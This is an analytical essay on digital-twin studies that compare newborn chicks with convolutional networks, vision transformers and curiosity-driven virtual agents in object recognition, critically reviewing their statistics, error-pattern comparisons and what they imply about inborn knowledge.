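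Existing studies give only hints about how much experience a chick needs to learn an object. In their 2016 experiment with fast and slow objects, Wood and Wood described object recognition as "learned rapidly" in a slowly changing world, but those chicks had also spent a week with their object. In *Measuring the speed of newborn object recognition in controlled visual worlds*, Wood and Wood (2017) studied how fast a chick recognises an object it already knows, which is separate from how much experience it needed to learn it. A network can likewise classify an image in a fraction of a second after days of training.

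Wood and Wood's 2015 study gives better evidence that chicks can manage with few on-screen views. Chicks raised with only three images of an object still did better than chance when they saw it from new angles. Training a network in a chamber with the same three images would test whether it needs more distinct views than a chick. Training it on the 80,000 images from the original animation cannot test this.

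Hours of experience are not enough by themselves either. Converting hours to data by counting every 100 milliseconds equally would give about the same amount to chicks raised with jumbled photographs and chicks that saw the photographs grouped by object, but most chicks in the jumbled group failed to learn.

To compare the speed of learning directly, researchers would have to raise separate groups of chicks with the object for different lengths of time, such as two hours, a day and three days, and then test them on new views. Imprinting would make this difficult, because chicks tested early could keep learning during the tests. Short tests soon after rearing would reduce the problem.

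### In what sense networks are no hungrier than chicks

Pandey and colleagues' claim holds for the environment and the recorded input. A network trained on images of one object in one room can learn features that distinguish the two objects, using far less recorded footage than a chick could collect in its first week. This answers the original complaint that networks need millions of photographs of a thousand kinds of object before they can recognise anything from a new angle.

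The stronger claim that networks learn as efficiently as chicks has no such support. Some of the CNNs had fewer presentations than a chick gets in a week, while the ViTs and the CNNs trained through time had more. Nobody knows how a presentation or a weight update compares with 100 milliseconds of brain activity, or how little of that week a chick would have needed to learn.

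## Whether chicks and networks succeed and fail alike

A chick and a network can both average 70% correct but have different patterns of errors. The chick might do about equally well from every angle, while the network makes no errors in half of the viewpoint ranges and is wrong more often than right in the rest. To find out whether they learn the same things, researchers have to compare their errors as well as their averages.

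### Errors across the twelve viewpoint ranges

In their 2024 paper, Pandey and colleagues correlated each network's scores in the 12 viewpoint ranges with the chicks' average scores in the same ranges. A correlation near 1 means the network and the chicks do well and badly in the same ranges, and a correlation near 0 means their patterns are unrelated. The correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall, so a network that scored ten points below the chicks in every range would still have a correlation of 1.

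The researchers set the standard by measuring how closely individual chicks matched the group. They correlated each chick's 12 scores with the group average, then averaged those correlations. They did this once with the chick included in the group average, which inflates the result because the chick is partly compared with itself, and once with it left out. All the networks trained through time, except the smallest ViT-CoT, reached or exceeded the average chick's correlation. Pandey and colleagues conclude that these networks succeed and fail in the same pattern as the chicks.

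This standard is low because each of a single chick's scores comes from only 14 trials and is noisy. A chick with a true success rate of 70% in some range could easily score 58% or 82%. A network classifies a thousand or more images per range, so its scores have very little of this noise.

The chicks' split-half reliability of 0.84 gives a rough idea of where the bar lies. If the average of n = 35 chicks has a reliability of R = 0.84, the reliability r of one chick's pattern is:

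r = R ÷ [n − (n − 1)R] = 0.84 ÷ (35 − 34 × 0.84) ≈ 0.13

The expected correlation between one chick and the average of the others is then about √(0.13 × 0.84), or 0.33. Including the chick in the average raises the correlation to about 0.39. These estimates assume that all the chicks are equally reliable. A network that matched the chicks' true pattern exactly would correlate with their measured average at √0.84, or about 0.92, falling short of 1 only because of the noise left in the average.

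A network can therefore pass the test and still be far from a perfect match. A correlation of 0.4 would account for 16% of the variation in the chicks' average scores, while a perfect model could account for 84%. With only 12 ranges, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.58 to differ significantly from zero at the conventional 5% level. Pandey and colleagues point out that a network with the chicks' pattern but less variability would exceed the average chick. A network with a rather different pattern could also exceed it by being less noisy than a chick, so exceeding the average chick does not show that a network shares the chicks' pattern.

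The comparison also needs a baseline, because some views may be hard for any observer. In Wood and Wood's 2015 experiment, chicks did worse when fewer of the object's pixels were visible. A rule that only counted visible pixels might partly match the chicks' pattern, and so might an untrained network. Pandey and colleagues mention neither in their account of the analysis. They also describe the match only for networks trained through time, so their account does not show that learning from time produced the match.

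A range can also be hard for chicks and networks for different reasons. Wood and Wood, who later reused data from chicks tested on the 12 ranges, explained that the unfamiliar object always appeared in the range the chick had watched in its first week. A chick's score therefore depends both on how well it recognizes its own object in a new range and on how strongly the familiar range draws it to the other object. The probe classifies both objects in the same new range, so its score depends on how different they look in that range.

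### Predicting the chicks' choices from network features

Lee and colleagues did include untrained networks when they compared networks with chicks in June 2021. Their prototype readout, which compares a test image with the average of the familiar ones, was one of two models of categorisation from psychology that they used to predict the chicks' choices. The other, the exemplar model, stores every familiar image x and adds up the test image's similarity to each:

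Sim(y) = Σ e^(−βD(y, x))

D is the same weighted distance as in the prototype model, and β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The researchers fitted the weights to part of the chicks' data and tested the predictions on conditions they had left out.

Log-loss and correlation measure the success of the model's predictions. Log-loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the chick made, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.693. The correlation compares predicted and actual accuracy across the test conditions.

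| Features | Log-loss, prototype | Log-loss, exemplar | Correlation, prototype | Correlation, exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.640 | 0.641 | 0.407 | 0.442 |
| Trained with labels | 0.608 | 0.606 | 0.464 | 0.543 |
| SimCLR | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.449 | 0.649 |
| Autoencoder | 0.622 | 0.616 | 0.398 | 0.561 |
| Variational autoencoder, standard | 0.675 | 0.673 | −0.190 | −0.152 |
| Variational autoencoder, stronger constraint | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

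Networks trained with labels often overestimated the chicks' accuracy. SimCLR and the autoencoder mostly underestimated it but captured more of the chicks' pattern of confusions. The two variational autoencoders predicted the chicks' behavior worse than an untrained network did, although Lee and colleagues had expected the constraint on these models' codes to help.

The untrained network reached a correlation of 0.44 with the exemplar model, and SimCLR raised this to 0.65. The researchers put the reliability of the chicks' data at 0.753, so by the same reasoning as before, a perfect model could reach about 0.87. Training therefore brought the features closer to the chicks' behaviour, but much of the match existed before training. With the prototype model, training made almost no difference. SimCLR scored 0.04 above the untrained network, and the autoencoder scored slightly below it.

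The log-losses are less impressive than they look. The chicks were right in about 70% of trials. If the researchers scored each trial as right or wrong, a rule that ignored the images and always gave the imprinted object a 70% chance would have a log-loss of about 0.61, close to the best in the table. These networks had also trained on both objects from all the test viewpoints. The study is useful mainly because it shows how closely an untrained network can match the chicks, which the 2024 analysis leaves open.

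### Choosing between objects without labels

In the 2024 label-free test, a decoder trained only on the imprinted object had to reconstruct that object more accurately than the unfamiliar one. Pandey and colleagues report the results as t values, which grow with the number of images as well as with the size of the difference. Their statistics imply about 2,400 images of each object, if the two groups were equal. The difference between the average errors, measured in standard deviations, is then:

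d = t × √(1/2,400 + 1/2,400) ≈ 0.029t

| Network | t | d |
|---|---|---|
| CNN, 10 layers | 9.0 | 0.26 |
| ViT-CoT, 1 layer | 6.1 | 0.18 |
| ViT-CoT, 3 layers | 8.0 | 0.23 |
| ViT-CoT, 6 layers | 7.5 | 0.22 |
| ViT-CoT, 9 layers | 1.4 | 0.04 |

The differences are small, and the largest ViT-CoT's was not statistically significant (p = .15). If the errors follow a bell curve, a d of 0.26 means that a random image of the unfamiliar object has a larger error than a random image of the imprinted object about 57% of the time. For the smallest ViT-CoT, the rate is 55%. A network could tell the objects apart more reliably if it pooled its errors over many images, as a chick can.

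The tiny p values, below 10⁻¹⁵ for the CNN, also suggest more certainty than the design allows, because the test treats images as independent when they came from only 12 networks of each kind. The differences among those 12 would be better evidence of whether a newly trained network would pass. But half of the networks trained on object A and half on object B, so the result cannot come simply from one object being easier to draw.

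The largest ViT-CoT may have failed because a few very large errors hid a preference like that of the smaller networks. Its statistical test has about 2,399 degrees of freedom, compared with almost 4,800 for the others. With 2,400 images in each group, the figure is that low only when the errors for one object vary far more than those for the other.

Which ViT seems least like a chick depends on whether researchers use the label-free test or the correlation across viewpoint ranges. The smallest ViT fell short on the correlation but passed the label-free test, and the largest did the opposite. Researchers could combine the tests by calculating the label-free preference separately for each range and correlating it with the chicks' scores. This would compare errors on nearly the same task.

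### Objects without surfaces

A shared failure can be more informative than a shared success, because many different learners can solve an easy task. For *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, Wood and Wood looked for conditions in which chicks do not learn to recognise objects. They raised chicks with line drawings, which show an object's edges but not its colour, texture or shading, and tested them with line drawings too. They compared these chicks with chicks raised with ordinary surfaced objects in earlier studies.

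The first experiment used the two objects and the 60-degree arc from 2013. In the second, the object made a full turn every 15 seconds, which gave the chicks six times as many views. The chicks then chose between their own object turning about a new axis and an unfamiliar object turning about the familiar axis. The third experiment used sequences of four flat red shapes, either filled in or in outline.

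The table gives the results. Here d is the distance of the group's average from chance, divided by the spread among the chicks.

| Experiment | Surfaced: d | Surfaced: chicks above chance | Line drawings: d | Line drawings: chicks above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One object, 60-degree arc | 2.94 | 11 of 11 | 0.44 | 4 of 12 |
| 2. One object, full turn | 2.48 | 10 of 10 | 0.22 | 1 of 10 |
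| 3. Flat red shapes | 1.35 | 8 of 12 | 0.41 | 1 of 10 |

None of the line-drawing groups did reliably better than chance, although the chicks had spent over 100 hours with the drawings. In the second and third experiments, one chick scored reliably below chance.

The six chicks raised with a drawing of Object 2 in the first experiment were an exception, because they did choose it reliably (p = .003). The six raised with Object 1 did not choose their object, and their negative effect size suggests that they also leaned towards Object 2, though not reliably. Chicks that simply preferred the drawing of Object 2 would produce this pattern without recognising anything.

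Weak imprinting explains part of the failure. In the first two experiments, the chicks stayed near the drawings, but less consistently than other chicks stayed near surfaced objects. Wood and Wood accept that this probably lowered their scores, but report that even the chicks that imprinted strongly on a drawing recognised it poorly. When the third experiment removed the difference in colour, both groups imprinted about equally strongly. The chicks with outlines still did worse, which is the best evidence that surfaces matter. But an average slightly above chance in ten chicks does not rule out weak recognition, and chicks might see two drawings as different but treat them as the same kind of thing.

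Wood and Wood proposed the result as a test for computer models. A good model of a chick should learn to recognise objects when it trains on objects with surfaces, but not when it trains only on line drawings. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2024), in *Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains*, ran this test on digital twins of the chick experiments, training CNNs and ViTs with the same time-based objective. Like the chicks, the ViTs learned from ordinary objects but not from line drawings, whereas the CNNs learned from both.

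CNNs were therefore the worse model of the chick, even though they had outscored ViTs on the 2013 task. A comparison of scores alone would have favoured them. Pandey and colleagues conclude that transformers can be accurate models of visual learning.

A simpler explanation is that line drawings make the task harder for every learner, and the weaker network drops to chance first. The ViTs scored lower with ordinary objects, so they were already closer to chance. Researchers could test this by weakening a CNN until it only matches the ViTs on ordinary objects, then training it on drawings. The small 4-layer CNN would be a good candidate. If it still learned from the drawings, general ability alone would not explain the difference between the two designs.

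The ViTs and the chicks might also have failed for different reasons. If the ViTs trained on coarse images, as in the main study, thin lines could have blurred or disappeared when the agent was far from the screen. Repeating the experiment with finer images would show whether this matters.

Wood and Wood suggest that young brains may need to see objects with surfaces before they develop cells that respond to edges and lines. But in their 2026 retinal-wave study, Pandey and colleagues said that newborn visual systems already have edge-sensitive early layers. If that is true of chicks, a lack of edge-sensitive cells cannot explain why chicks fail with line drawings.

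The idea that the ViT is the better model faces a similar difficulty. In the main 2024 paper, Pandey and colleagues speculated that retinal waves turn a generic, transformer-like system into a CNN-like one by hatching. A newly hatched chick should then learn from line drawings, as the CNNs did, unless its CNN-like organisation is looser than the fixed structure of a real CNN. Training a ViT first on retinal waves and then on line drawings would test this directly. If the ViT learned to recognise the drawings, prenatal training would have made it less like a chick.

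Other animals can recognise objects in line drawings. Wood and Wood cite chimpanzees and pigeons as examples. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) cites brain-imaging research in which line drawings and colour photographs produced comparably strong, category-specific activity in people's visual cortex. These animals and people had seen real objects for months or years before the tests. Nobody has reported whether chicks or ViTs can recognise drawings after a period of seeing objects with surfaces.

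### Grouping objects by shape or colour

All these comparisons use scores or choices. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, instead examined the networks' internal representations. They showed the networks 16 objects, combining four shapes with four colours, and measured the distance between the representations of every pair, which requires no labelled probe. A network groups by colour if objects of the same colour lie closest together, and by shape if objects of the same shape do.

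Untrained ViTs grouped the objects by colour. The researchers then trained them in a virtual chamber with one rotating object, modelled on an earlier experiment in which chicks learned to recognise objects by shape. After training, the three larger ViTs grouped new objects by shape, but the smallest did not. When the researchers shuffled the order of the training images, neither ViTs nor CNNs learned to group by shape. This only partly matches the chicks' difficulty with objects that do not move smoothly or that appear in jumbled sequences, because shuffling every image also removes the smooth changes caused by the agent's own movement, which the chicks still had.

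The researchers also restricted what the agent could see by keeping its head still in one condition and having it jump between locations instead of walking in others. Under these restrictions, most of the ViTs only partly learned to group by shape, while the CNNs still learned to do so. Pandey and colleagues think that brains are more like transformers, partly because of the line-drawing result. The restricted conditions can't yet provide further support for that view, because no one has raised chicks under the same restrictions.

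A correct choice between two objects may reveal little about whether a network relies more on colour or shape. In this study, ViTs trained on video from an adult's head camera with unaltered colours continued to group objects by colour. They grouped objects by shape only when the researchers randomly changed the colours or removed them from some images. Yet in the 2024 study, ViTs with the same design and time-based objective, trained on the same collection of everyday video without altered copies, could tell object A from object B at new angles. Those two objects had similar colours, so the test could not show whether a network would normally prioritise colour over shape.

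Chicks would not necessarily prioritise shape. The 2025 study describes them as having robust shape perception soon after hatching, but Wood and Wood's line-drawing study cites extensive evidence that colour is one of the most distinctive things chicks learn during imprinting. Testing chicks with the same 16 objects, or with pairs in which shape and colour conflict, would show how their grouping compares with the networks'.

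### From matching behaviour to matching representations

Pandey and colleagues (2024) call the correlation across viewpoint ranges "representational similarity", but it compares scores, not representations. Different features can produce the same scores. If a chick recognises an object by its pointed tip and a network responds to the whole outline, both will do badly in ranges that turn the tip away and foreshorten the outline, and their errors may correlate strongly. Pandey and colleagues concede that the networks, like the chicks, may rely on parts or flat patterns.

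Researchers could separate these possibilities by covering or altering parts of the object. In the example, hiding the tip would lower the chick's accuracy much more than the network's. Researchers could also search for pairs of images that two networks classify differently and see which network's responses match the chicks'. Such images would be more informative than views that are hard for nearly every learner.

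In Pandey and colleagues' 2023 study, attention maps of the largest ViT suggested that different heads responded to whole objects, parts of objects, the floor and depth. The researchers judged this by eye, and there is no corresponding map for a chick. They also say that the viewpoint information the networks kept agrees with earlier findings in chicks. In the second line-drawing experiment, however, chicks raised with objects that had surfaces showed no reliable preference for familiar views of their object over new ones, though they may have noticed the difference without acting on it.

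Neural recordings would allow a more direct comparison, and Pak and colleagues suggest adding them to digital-twin studies. For example, researchers could record a chick's neural responses to the 24 test animations and calculate how much the responses to each pair differ. This would give 276 distances to compare with a network's, instead of 12 scores. The comparison would still need untrained networks and raw pixels as baselines, since two systems can have similar distances just because both reflect how similar the images are.

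Research on macaques has gone further. *Probing the Neural Basis of Visual Abstraction* reports that monkeys' accuracy on individual sketches correlated at 0.42 with the predictions of AlexNet, an early CNN. Noise in the monkeys' data limited the correlation to about 0.4, so AlexNet did as well as could be measured. The researchers also recorded from 384 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and a linear classifier could identify the drawn object from this activity with about 83% accuracy. This shows that the area carries information about the object, but not that it arranges that information as AlexNet does. The behavioural match is also inconclusive, because a ceiling of 0.4 means that most of the variation in the monkeys' measured accuracy was noise.

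If chicks and networks share representations, the cause might be the world that both learn from. Solid objects change gradually in appearance as they turn, and some angles hide more of them than others, so any successful learner may have to pick up similar regularities. Pandey and colleagues cite research in which even fully connected networks, which have no built-in spatial structure, developed small local filters like a CNN's when their training data had the right local structure. Brains and networks could therefore develop similar representations by different methods, which weakens the 2026 paper's inference that "brains and transformers learn in common ways" because both develop edge-sensitive layers.

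The CNNs and ViTs had the same input and objective, yet only the ViTs failed on line drawings as the chicks did. This suggests that a learner's built-in structure, and not only its visual input, affects how closely it matches a chick. The result supports the idea of shared biases, unless the ViTs failed merely because they were weaker learners.

The ease of the test is still a plausible explanation for the correlation between chicks and networks across the 12 viewpoint ranges. A deep untrained CNN could tell A from B fairly well, and untrained features predicted some of the chicks' choices in 2021. If untrained networks also match the chicks' errors across the ranges, the correlation would be weak evidence about learning. Running untrained networks through the 2024 analysis would test this without new chicks.

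## Artificial chicks that gather their own input

Pandey and colleagues set in advance every image that the passive networks trained on, so what a network learned could not change what it saw next. A chick that has begun to imprint on an object walks towards it and then sees it larger and more often, so its learning and its visual input affect each other. To reproduce this loop, the laboratory put networks into virtual bodies and let them move around the chamber by themselves.

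### The newborn embodied Turing test

The researchers raise artificial chicks in a digital twin of a real rearing chamber, give them the same test as the real chicks and compare where both spend their time. They call this comparison a newborn embodied Turing test, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a person can tell its conversation from a human's. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024), an artificial animal passes if nobody could tell its behaviour from the real animal's.

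In practice, the researchers use a looser standard. They draw a "noise band" around the chicks' average score, as wide as the typical chick's distance from that average, and check whether the agents' average falls inside it. Agents that differ widely from one another could meet this standard, so the number of individual agents that succeed is just as important.

The test needs no labelled probe, because an agent responds as a chick does, by going to one of the screens. In the version that Pak and colleagues built in 2023, an agent receives images of 96 by 96 pixels from one forward-facing camera. It can move forwards or backwards, turn left or right, or stay still. Unlike the scripted camera, it cannot tilt its head or turn it separately from its body. A small encoder with two convolutional layers processes each image, and a policy network turns the result into a probability for each action.

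The policy learns by reinforcement learning. The agent receives a number called a reward after each action, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Programmers often give the reward for reaching a goal, such as finding food. But nobody feeds a chick for approaching its object, so Pak and colleagues calculated the reward from the agent's own visual input. They tried three such rewards, all of which favour novelty:

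- Intrinsic Curiosity rewards the agent when it predicts badly what it will see after an action.
- Random Network Distillation uses a fixed network with random weights to turn each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict the list, and the agent's reward is the prediction error, which is larger for unfamiliar images.
- Contrastive Curiosity gives a larger reward the further the representation of the current image is from those of earlier images. It learns the representation with a method adapted from SimCLR.

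### One training cycle

Each training episode starts with the agent at a random place in the chamber, facing a random direction. Suppose it sees a white wall with the edge of the object on the left. The encoder turns this image into a list of features, φ. The policy might then give turning left a 40% probability and share the rest among the other actions. The program picks an action at random according to these probabilities. If the agent turns left, the game engine draws the new view, with the object now in the centre.

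An agent with Intrinsic Curiosity also has a module that predicts the features of the new view from φ and the action, a. The reward depends on how surprising the actual features, φ′, are under that prediction. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of virtual zebrafish, gives it as:

r = −log p(φ′ | φ, a)

Here p is the probability that the module assigned to the features that actually followed. If the module's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width, the reward r is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, apart from constants. The reward is small when a turn reveals more white wall, which is easy to predict, and usually larger when a turn brings a moving object into view.

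The agent collects 2,048 steps in this way before the policy changes. An action can pay off later, so training also counts the rewards that follow it, at a discount of 1% for each step of delay:

R = r₁ + 0.99r₂ + 0.99²r₃ + …

A reward 100 steps away therefore counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected and lowers it for actions that led to less. It limits each update by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than about 20% of its previous value.

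The curiosity module trains on the same experience, so its predictions improve and the agent gets less and less reward for familiar scenes. The agent then collects another 2,048 steps with its new policy. This cycle repeats about 490 times over 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The researchers then freeze all the weights, to represent the end of the chick's critical period, and begin testing.

### Approaching the object without recognising it

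Pak and colleagues trained 312 agents, 26 with each of the three rewards in each of the four rearing conditions from 2013. To test for imprinting, they showed the familiar object on one screen and left the other blank. The table gives the share of time spent near the object. The reported statistics imply that the comparison used 23 of Wood's chicks.

| Learner | Number | Average time near object | Standard deviation |
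|---|---|---|---|
| Chicks | 23 | 88% | 7% |
| Agents, Intrinsic Curiosity | 104 | 67% | 15% |
| Agents, Random Network Distillation | 104 | 59% | 16% |
| Agents, Contrastive Curiosity | 104 | 50% | 15% |

All the chicks imprinted, but only 37% of the agents did. The Contrastive Curiosity agents averaged 50%, the score expected from wandering at random. However, their scores varied about twice as much as the uncertainty in a single agent's score would explain, so some probably learned to stay near the object and others near the blank screen.

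Some agents still imprinted, which is notable because the reward was not defined in terms of the object. The moving picture was the least predictable thing in a white room. But it repeated every six seconds, so the module could learn to predict it, and the reward for watching it should then have shrunk. This may be why the agents approached it so unreliably.

Recognition was much rarer. About 16 of the 312 agents (5%) recognised their object across new views, compared with 87% of the chicks. Each agent had 480 trials, 40 for each viewpoint range. If Pak and colleagues used the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, about eight agents would have passed by chance. Even if all 16 successes were real and came from imprinted agents, only about one in seven imprinted agents recognised its object.

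Another 21% of the agents reliably went to the wrong object. As in the chick experiment, the unfamiliar object appeared from the familiar angle and was often the closer match in raw pixels. Pak and colleagues call this preference for the wrong object view-dependent recognition and describe it as the agents' general tendency. It was four times as common as success, but about three-quarters of the agents showed no reliable preference.

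The agents also differed from one another far more than the chicks did. When Pak and colleagues mapped each learner by its 12 scores, most of the chicks lay close together and the agents were scattered. They speculate that a core feature of biological intelligence is a developmental program that leads most individuals to the same outcome. The agents may also have differed because early luck affects later input. An agent that happens to turn towards the object in its first episodes gets more practice at finding it than one that happens to face the walls. Chicks are exposed to the same kind of luck, so whatever makes most of them develop alike must work early, and it could be an inborn attraction to moving things.

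### One object on one background

Garimella and colleagues made imprinting much easier and gave the agents a different recognition test. They used an experiment that Wood and Wood published in 2021, in which 35 chicks each lived for five days with one object in front of one background picture. The two objects and three backgrounds formed six rearing conditions. The object turned fully around every 15 seconds.

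Because the object never appeared without its background, a learner that relied only on which features occur together would have no reason to separate the two. Similarly, a network trained on photographs where dumbbells mostly appeared in weightlifters' hands included hands and arms in its representation of a dumbbell. The rearing chamber did provide another clue, because the object moved and the background picture did not. Young infants use motion to work out which parts of a scene belong together.

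In the tests, each object could appear on any of the three backgrounds, turned by 0, 30 or 60 degrees, which gives 27 combinations. The chicks spent more time with their own object whether its background was familiar or new, even when the unfamiliar object had the familiar background. Their average was more than 1.2 standard deviations above chance in each of the four groups of background conditions, and more than 1.7 at each angle.

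The artificial chicks in this study received images of 64 by 64 pixels and could also look up and down. Garimella and colleagues did not reward them for curiosity. They gave them an "imprinting reward" for the size of the object in view:

reward = height of object × width of object ÷ area of the whole view

An agent received a reward of 0.25 when the object filled a quarter of its view, and nothing when the object was out of sight. The game engine calculated this reward from the object's location, so the reward built in the attraction that Pak and colleagues had hoped would develop by itself. Each design had 30 agents, five in each rearing condition.

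| Design | What changed | Agents that imprinted |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3-layer CNN, 0.6 million weights | 30 of 30 |
| Medium encoder | 10-layer CNN, 7 million weights | 30 of 30 |
| Large encoder | 18-layer CNN, 12 million weights | 28 of 30 |
| Motion-sensitive camera | Input shows only changes in brightness | 26 of 30 |
| Memory | Policy network retains earlier input | 30 of 30 |
| Longer training | 10,000 episodes instead of 1,000 | 26 of 30 |

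The direct reward made nearly all the agents approach the object, but no design produced an agent that recognised it independently of the background. Garimella and colleagues conclude that the agents had wrongly linked the object's features with those of the background.

The base agents' errors suggest that they simply followed the background and largely ignored the object. They performed at chance when both objects appeared on new backgrounds, which would also be expected if they had stored the object and background as a unit. But they also performed at chance when both objects appeared on the familiar background. One screen then showed the exact combination they had been raised with, and agents that had stored that combination should have preferred it.

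This is understandable because the agents could earn their reward without learning what the object looked like. During rearing, the object was always in front of its background, so an agent that walked up to the patterned screen earned as much as one that looked for the object.

The motion-sensitive camera converted each frame to greyscale, blurred it, subtracted the previous frame and kept only changes above a threshold. This removes the background and leaves the moving object when the agent stands still. But if the agent walks or turns, the whole background shifts across its view and shows up in the difference between frames. Motion may therefore still be useful, even though this way of detecting it was not enough for an agent that moves.

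### Why passive networks pass and agents fail

The passive networks learned features that separate Wood's two objects at new angles. Pak and colleagues took this as evidence that the encoders did not cause the agents' failure, and suspected the parts of the agent that handle memory, decisions and actions. But the CNNs that did well in 2021 had 18 layers and were trained to compare or rebuild images, while the encoder that fed an agent's policy had two convolutional layers and learned only what helped to earn rewards. That encoder may never have formed features that a probe could use.

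Too little training is the easiest explanation to rule out, at least for segmentation. A thousand episodes gave each agent a million images, 12 times as many as the passive networks' largest set. PPO went over each batch of experience ten times, so each agent received about 10 million image presentations, slightly more than the passive networks that were trained through time. Garimella and colleagues extended the training tenfold, because some networks begin to generalise only long after they have fitted their training data, but this did not help. Pak and colleagues' curiosity-driven agents also had a million steps, but the 2023 paper does not report a longer run.

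Scripted views explain at most part of the difference. Garimella and colleagues trained 10-layer CNNs through time on 80,000 images that a scripted agent had collected in each rearing condition. They then froze these encoders and put them in new agents, which had to learn only how to act. The agents still followed the background. However, the encoders may never have separated the object from the background, because their training images also contained only one background. A passive score for the same encoders would make the experiment more informative.

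The closest evidence for the view-invariance task comes from Pandey and colleagues' 2025 shape study, which restricted the camera's movements. Nine of ten three-layer ViTs learned to group objects by shape when the camera explored freely. Only four of another ten did so when the camera could jump from side to side but never nearer to or further from the screen. CNNs mostly learned under these restrictions. The agents that learned their own features had convolutional encoders, so a narrow range of views should have harmed them less than it would have harmed transformers, although an agent that stares at a wall gets worse input than any of these cameras did.

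The labelled probe is probably a larger part of the explanation. Garimella and colleagues gave some agents encoders that other researchers had trained on very large collections of images or video, including DINOv2 and Segment Anything, a model designed to cut objects out of pictures. These agents failed too, although some of the encoders' attention heads separated the object from the background. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had useful features but did not learn which ones to use. A probe learns which features to use from its labels. Without labels, the passive networks' preference for the imprinted object was small.

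A simple check would be to fit a linear probe to the encoders of agents that failed. If the probe could classify the objects at new angles, the agents' vision would be good enough and the problem would lie in how they choose. If it could not, the encoder would be part of the problem.

Neither a reward for novelty nor one for the object's size teaches an agent to prefer its own object, because an agent raised with one object never has to choose between objects. Chicks don't practise that choice in their first week either, so they must hatch with, or quickly develop, a tendency to compare what they see with what they remember and approach the better match. The artificial chicks had no such rule, but researchers could add one by using the label-free readout from the passive experiments. A decoder trained on the imprinted object would rebuild the image on each screen, and the agent would approach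 the screen whose image the decoder rebuilt more accurately.

Curiosity can produce a preference for the familiar, as imprinting does, but it is an odd substitute for that tendency because it rewards an agent for encountering what it cannot yet predict. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) showed this effect in artificial fish raised in groups. Much like the artificial chicks, the fish used PPO and four versions of curiosity. Each fish learned to follow its companions, which were the least predictable things in the tank, and continued to do so after the researchers froze the weights.

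When given a choice between a group of the familiar colour and a group of another colour, most of the artificial fish spent nearly all their time with the familiar group. Real zebrafish in a similar test spent about 62% of their time with it. The preference became much weaker when McGraw and colleagues cut the curiosity reward to a thousandth of its strength, and almost disappeared when they raised each fish alone. Curiosity therefore contributed substantially to the preference, but the companions also kept changing their behaviour as they learned, which an animation on a screen cannot do.

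The fish also had an easier choice, because colour alone separated the two groups. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), agents raised alone preferred the object they had grown up with to objects of a new colour or shape. The curiosity-driven chicks had to ignore both a large change in the object's appearance and the pull of the familiar angle on the other screen. Testing a network with a probe involves no such pull. The difficulty of the test explains why agents can succeed with fish colours and fail with rotated objects, and part of why passive networks score better, but not why real chicks pass.

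The agent's body may matter too. A chick standing between the screens can see much more of the chamber than an agent with one forward-facing camera. An agent without memory sees one object at a time and cannot compare it with the other before deciding whether to approach. Adding memory did not help in the segmentation study, but those agents still had one camera and a reward that never required comparison. McGraw and colleagues found that eye position affected how their artificial fish grouped. With a single eye at the front, the artificial fish mostly lined up front to back, while real fish swam both beside and behind one another. Garimella and colleagues' benchmark includes a two-eyed agent with a chick's field of view, but they report scores only for one-eyed agents.

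None of these explanations covers both studies on its own. The segmentation results are hardest to explain by too little training or small encoders. They fit best with agents that have no reason to learn what the object looks like and no rule for using that knowledge when a second object appears. For view-invariance, the cleanest missing experiment is to put a passive encoder that has already passed the probe test into an agent and raise that agent in the 2013 chamber. The encoder would already be known to work on that task, so any remaining failure would have to come from how the agent chooses.

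### Agents since 2024

No published agent appears to have passed either chick test by October 2026. Other researchers can replace the encoder, policy, reward or eyes in the laboratory's public benchmark. The software's documentation, buildingamind's *Newborn Embodied Turing Test (NETT)* (2024), lists two research papers, one on view-invariance and one on visual parsing (also called segmentation).

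Work on other animals has moved towards comparing many rewards at once. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 20 kinds of intrinsic motivation in a detailed virtual fruit fly body. Their paper, *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, has the same main title as the zebrafish study. They compared the agents with recordings from whole fly brains, in which signs of a fly's next spontaneous movement appear more than ten seconds in advance, and concluded that hierarchical exploration captured these signals. One of their methods, DIAYN, rewards an agent for developing clearly different behaviours, and activity in the agent's network followed a rule found in the two halves of the fly's brain. The study did not test object recognition, but it covered far more rewards than the three that Pak and colleagues tried with artificial chicks.

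The Indiana laboratory has meanwhile put more emphasis on bodies. In the abstract of *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, a March 2026 talk in Frankfurt, Samantha Wood (2026) wrote that perceptual and cognitive capacities can emerge when flexible, general-purpose networks are coupled with bodies suited to their task. The abstract gives no scores for artificial chicks.

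## What the comparison says about inborn knowledge

Wood concluded in 2013 that chicks hatch able to recognise objects from new angles, assuming that the chamber offered too little to learn the ability from. The network results undercut that assumption, so Pandey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that inborn object features aren't needed to explain what the chicks did. They proposed that the newborn brain has "powerful, robust, and generic temporal learning machinery", meaning a learner that picks up how views follow one another and isn't specialised for objects.

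This revised conclusion combines three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a generic learner can do the task, which the simulations support, subject to the doubts about the labelled probe. The second is that chicks learn the task this way, but a chick could hatch with ready-made features that do the same job as the ones a network learns, and it would get the same scores. The strongest is that chicks hatch with no other knowledge of objects. Pandey and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that such a learner, adapting to its environment before and after birth, will gradually develop the visual skills of young animals and humans, but success at telling two shapes apart can't show that.

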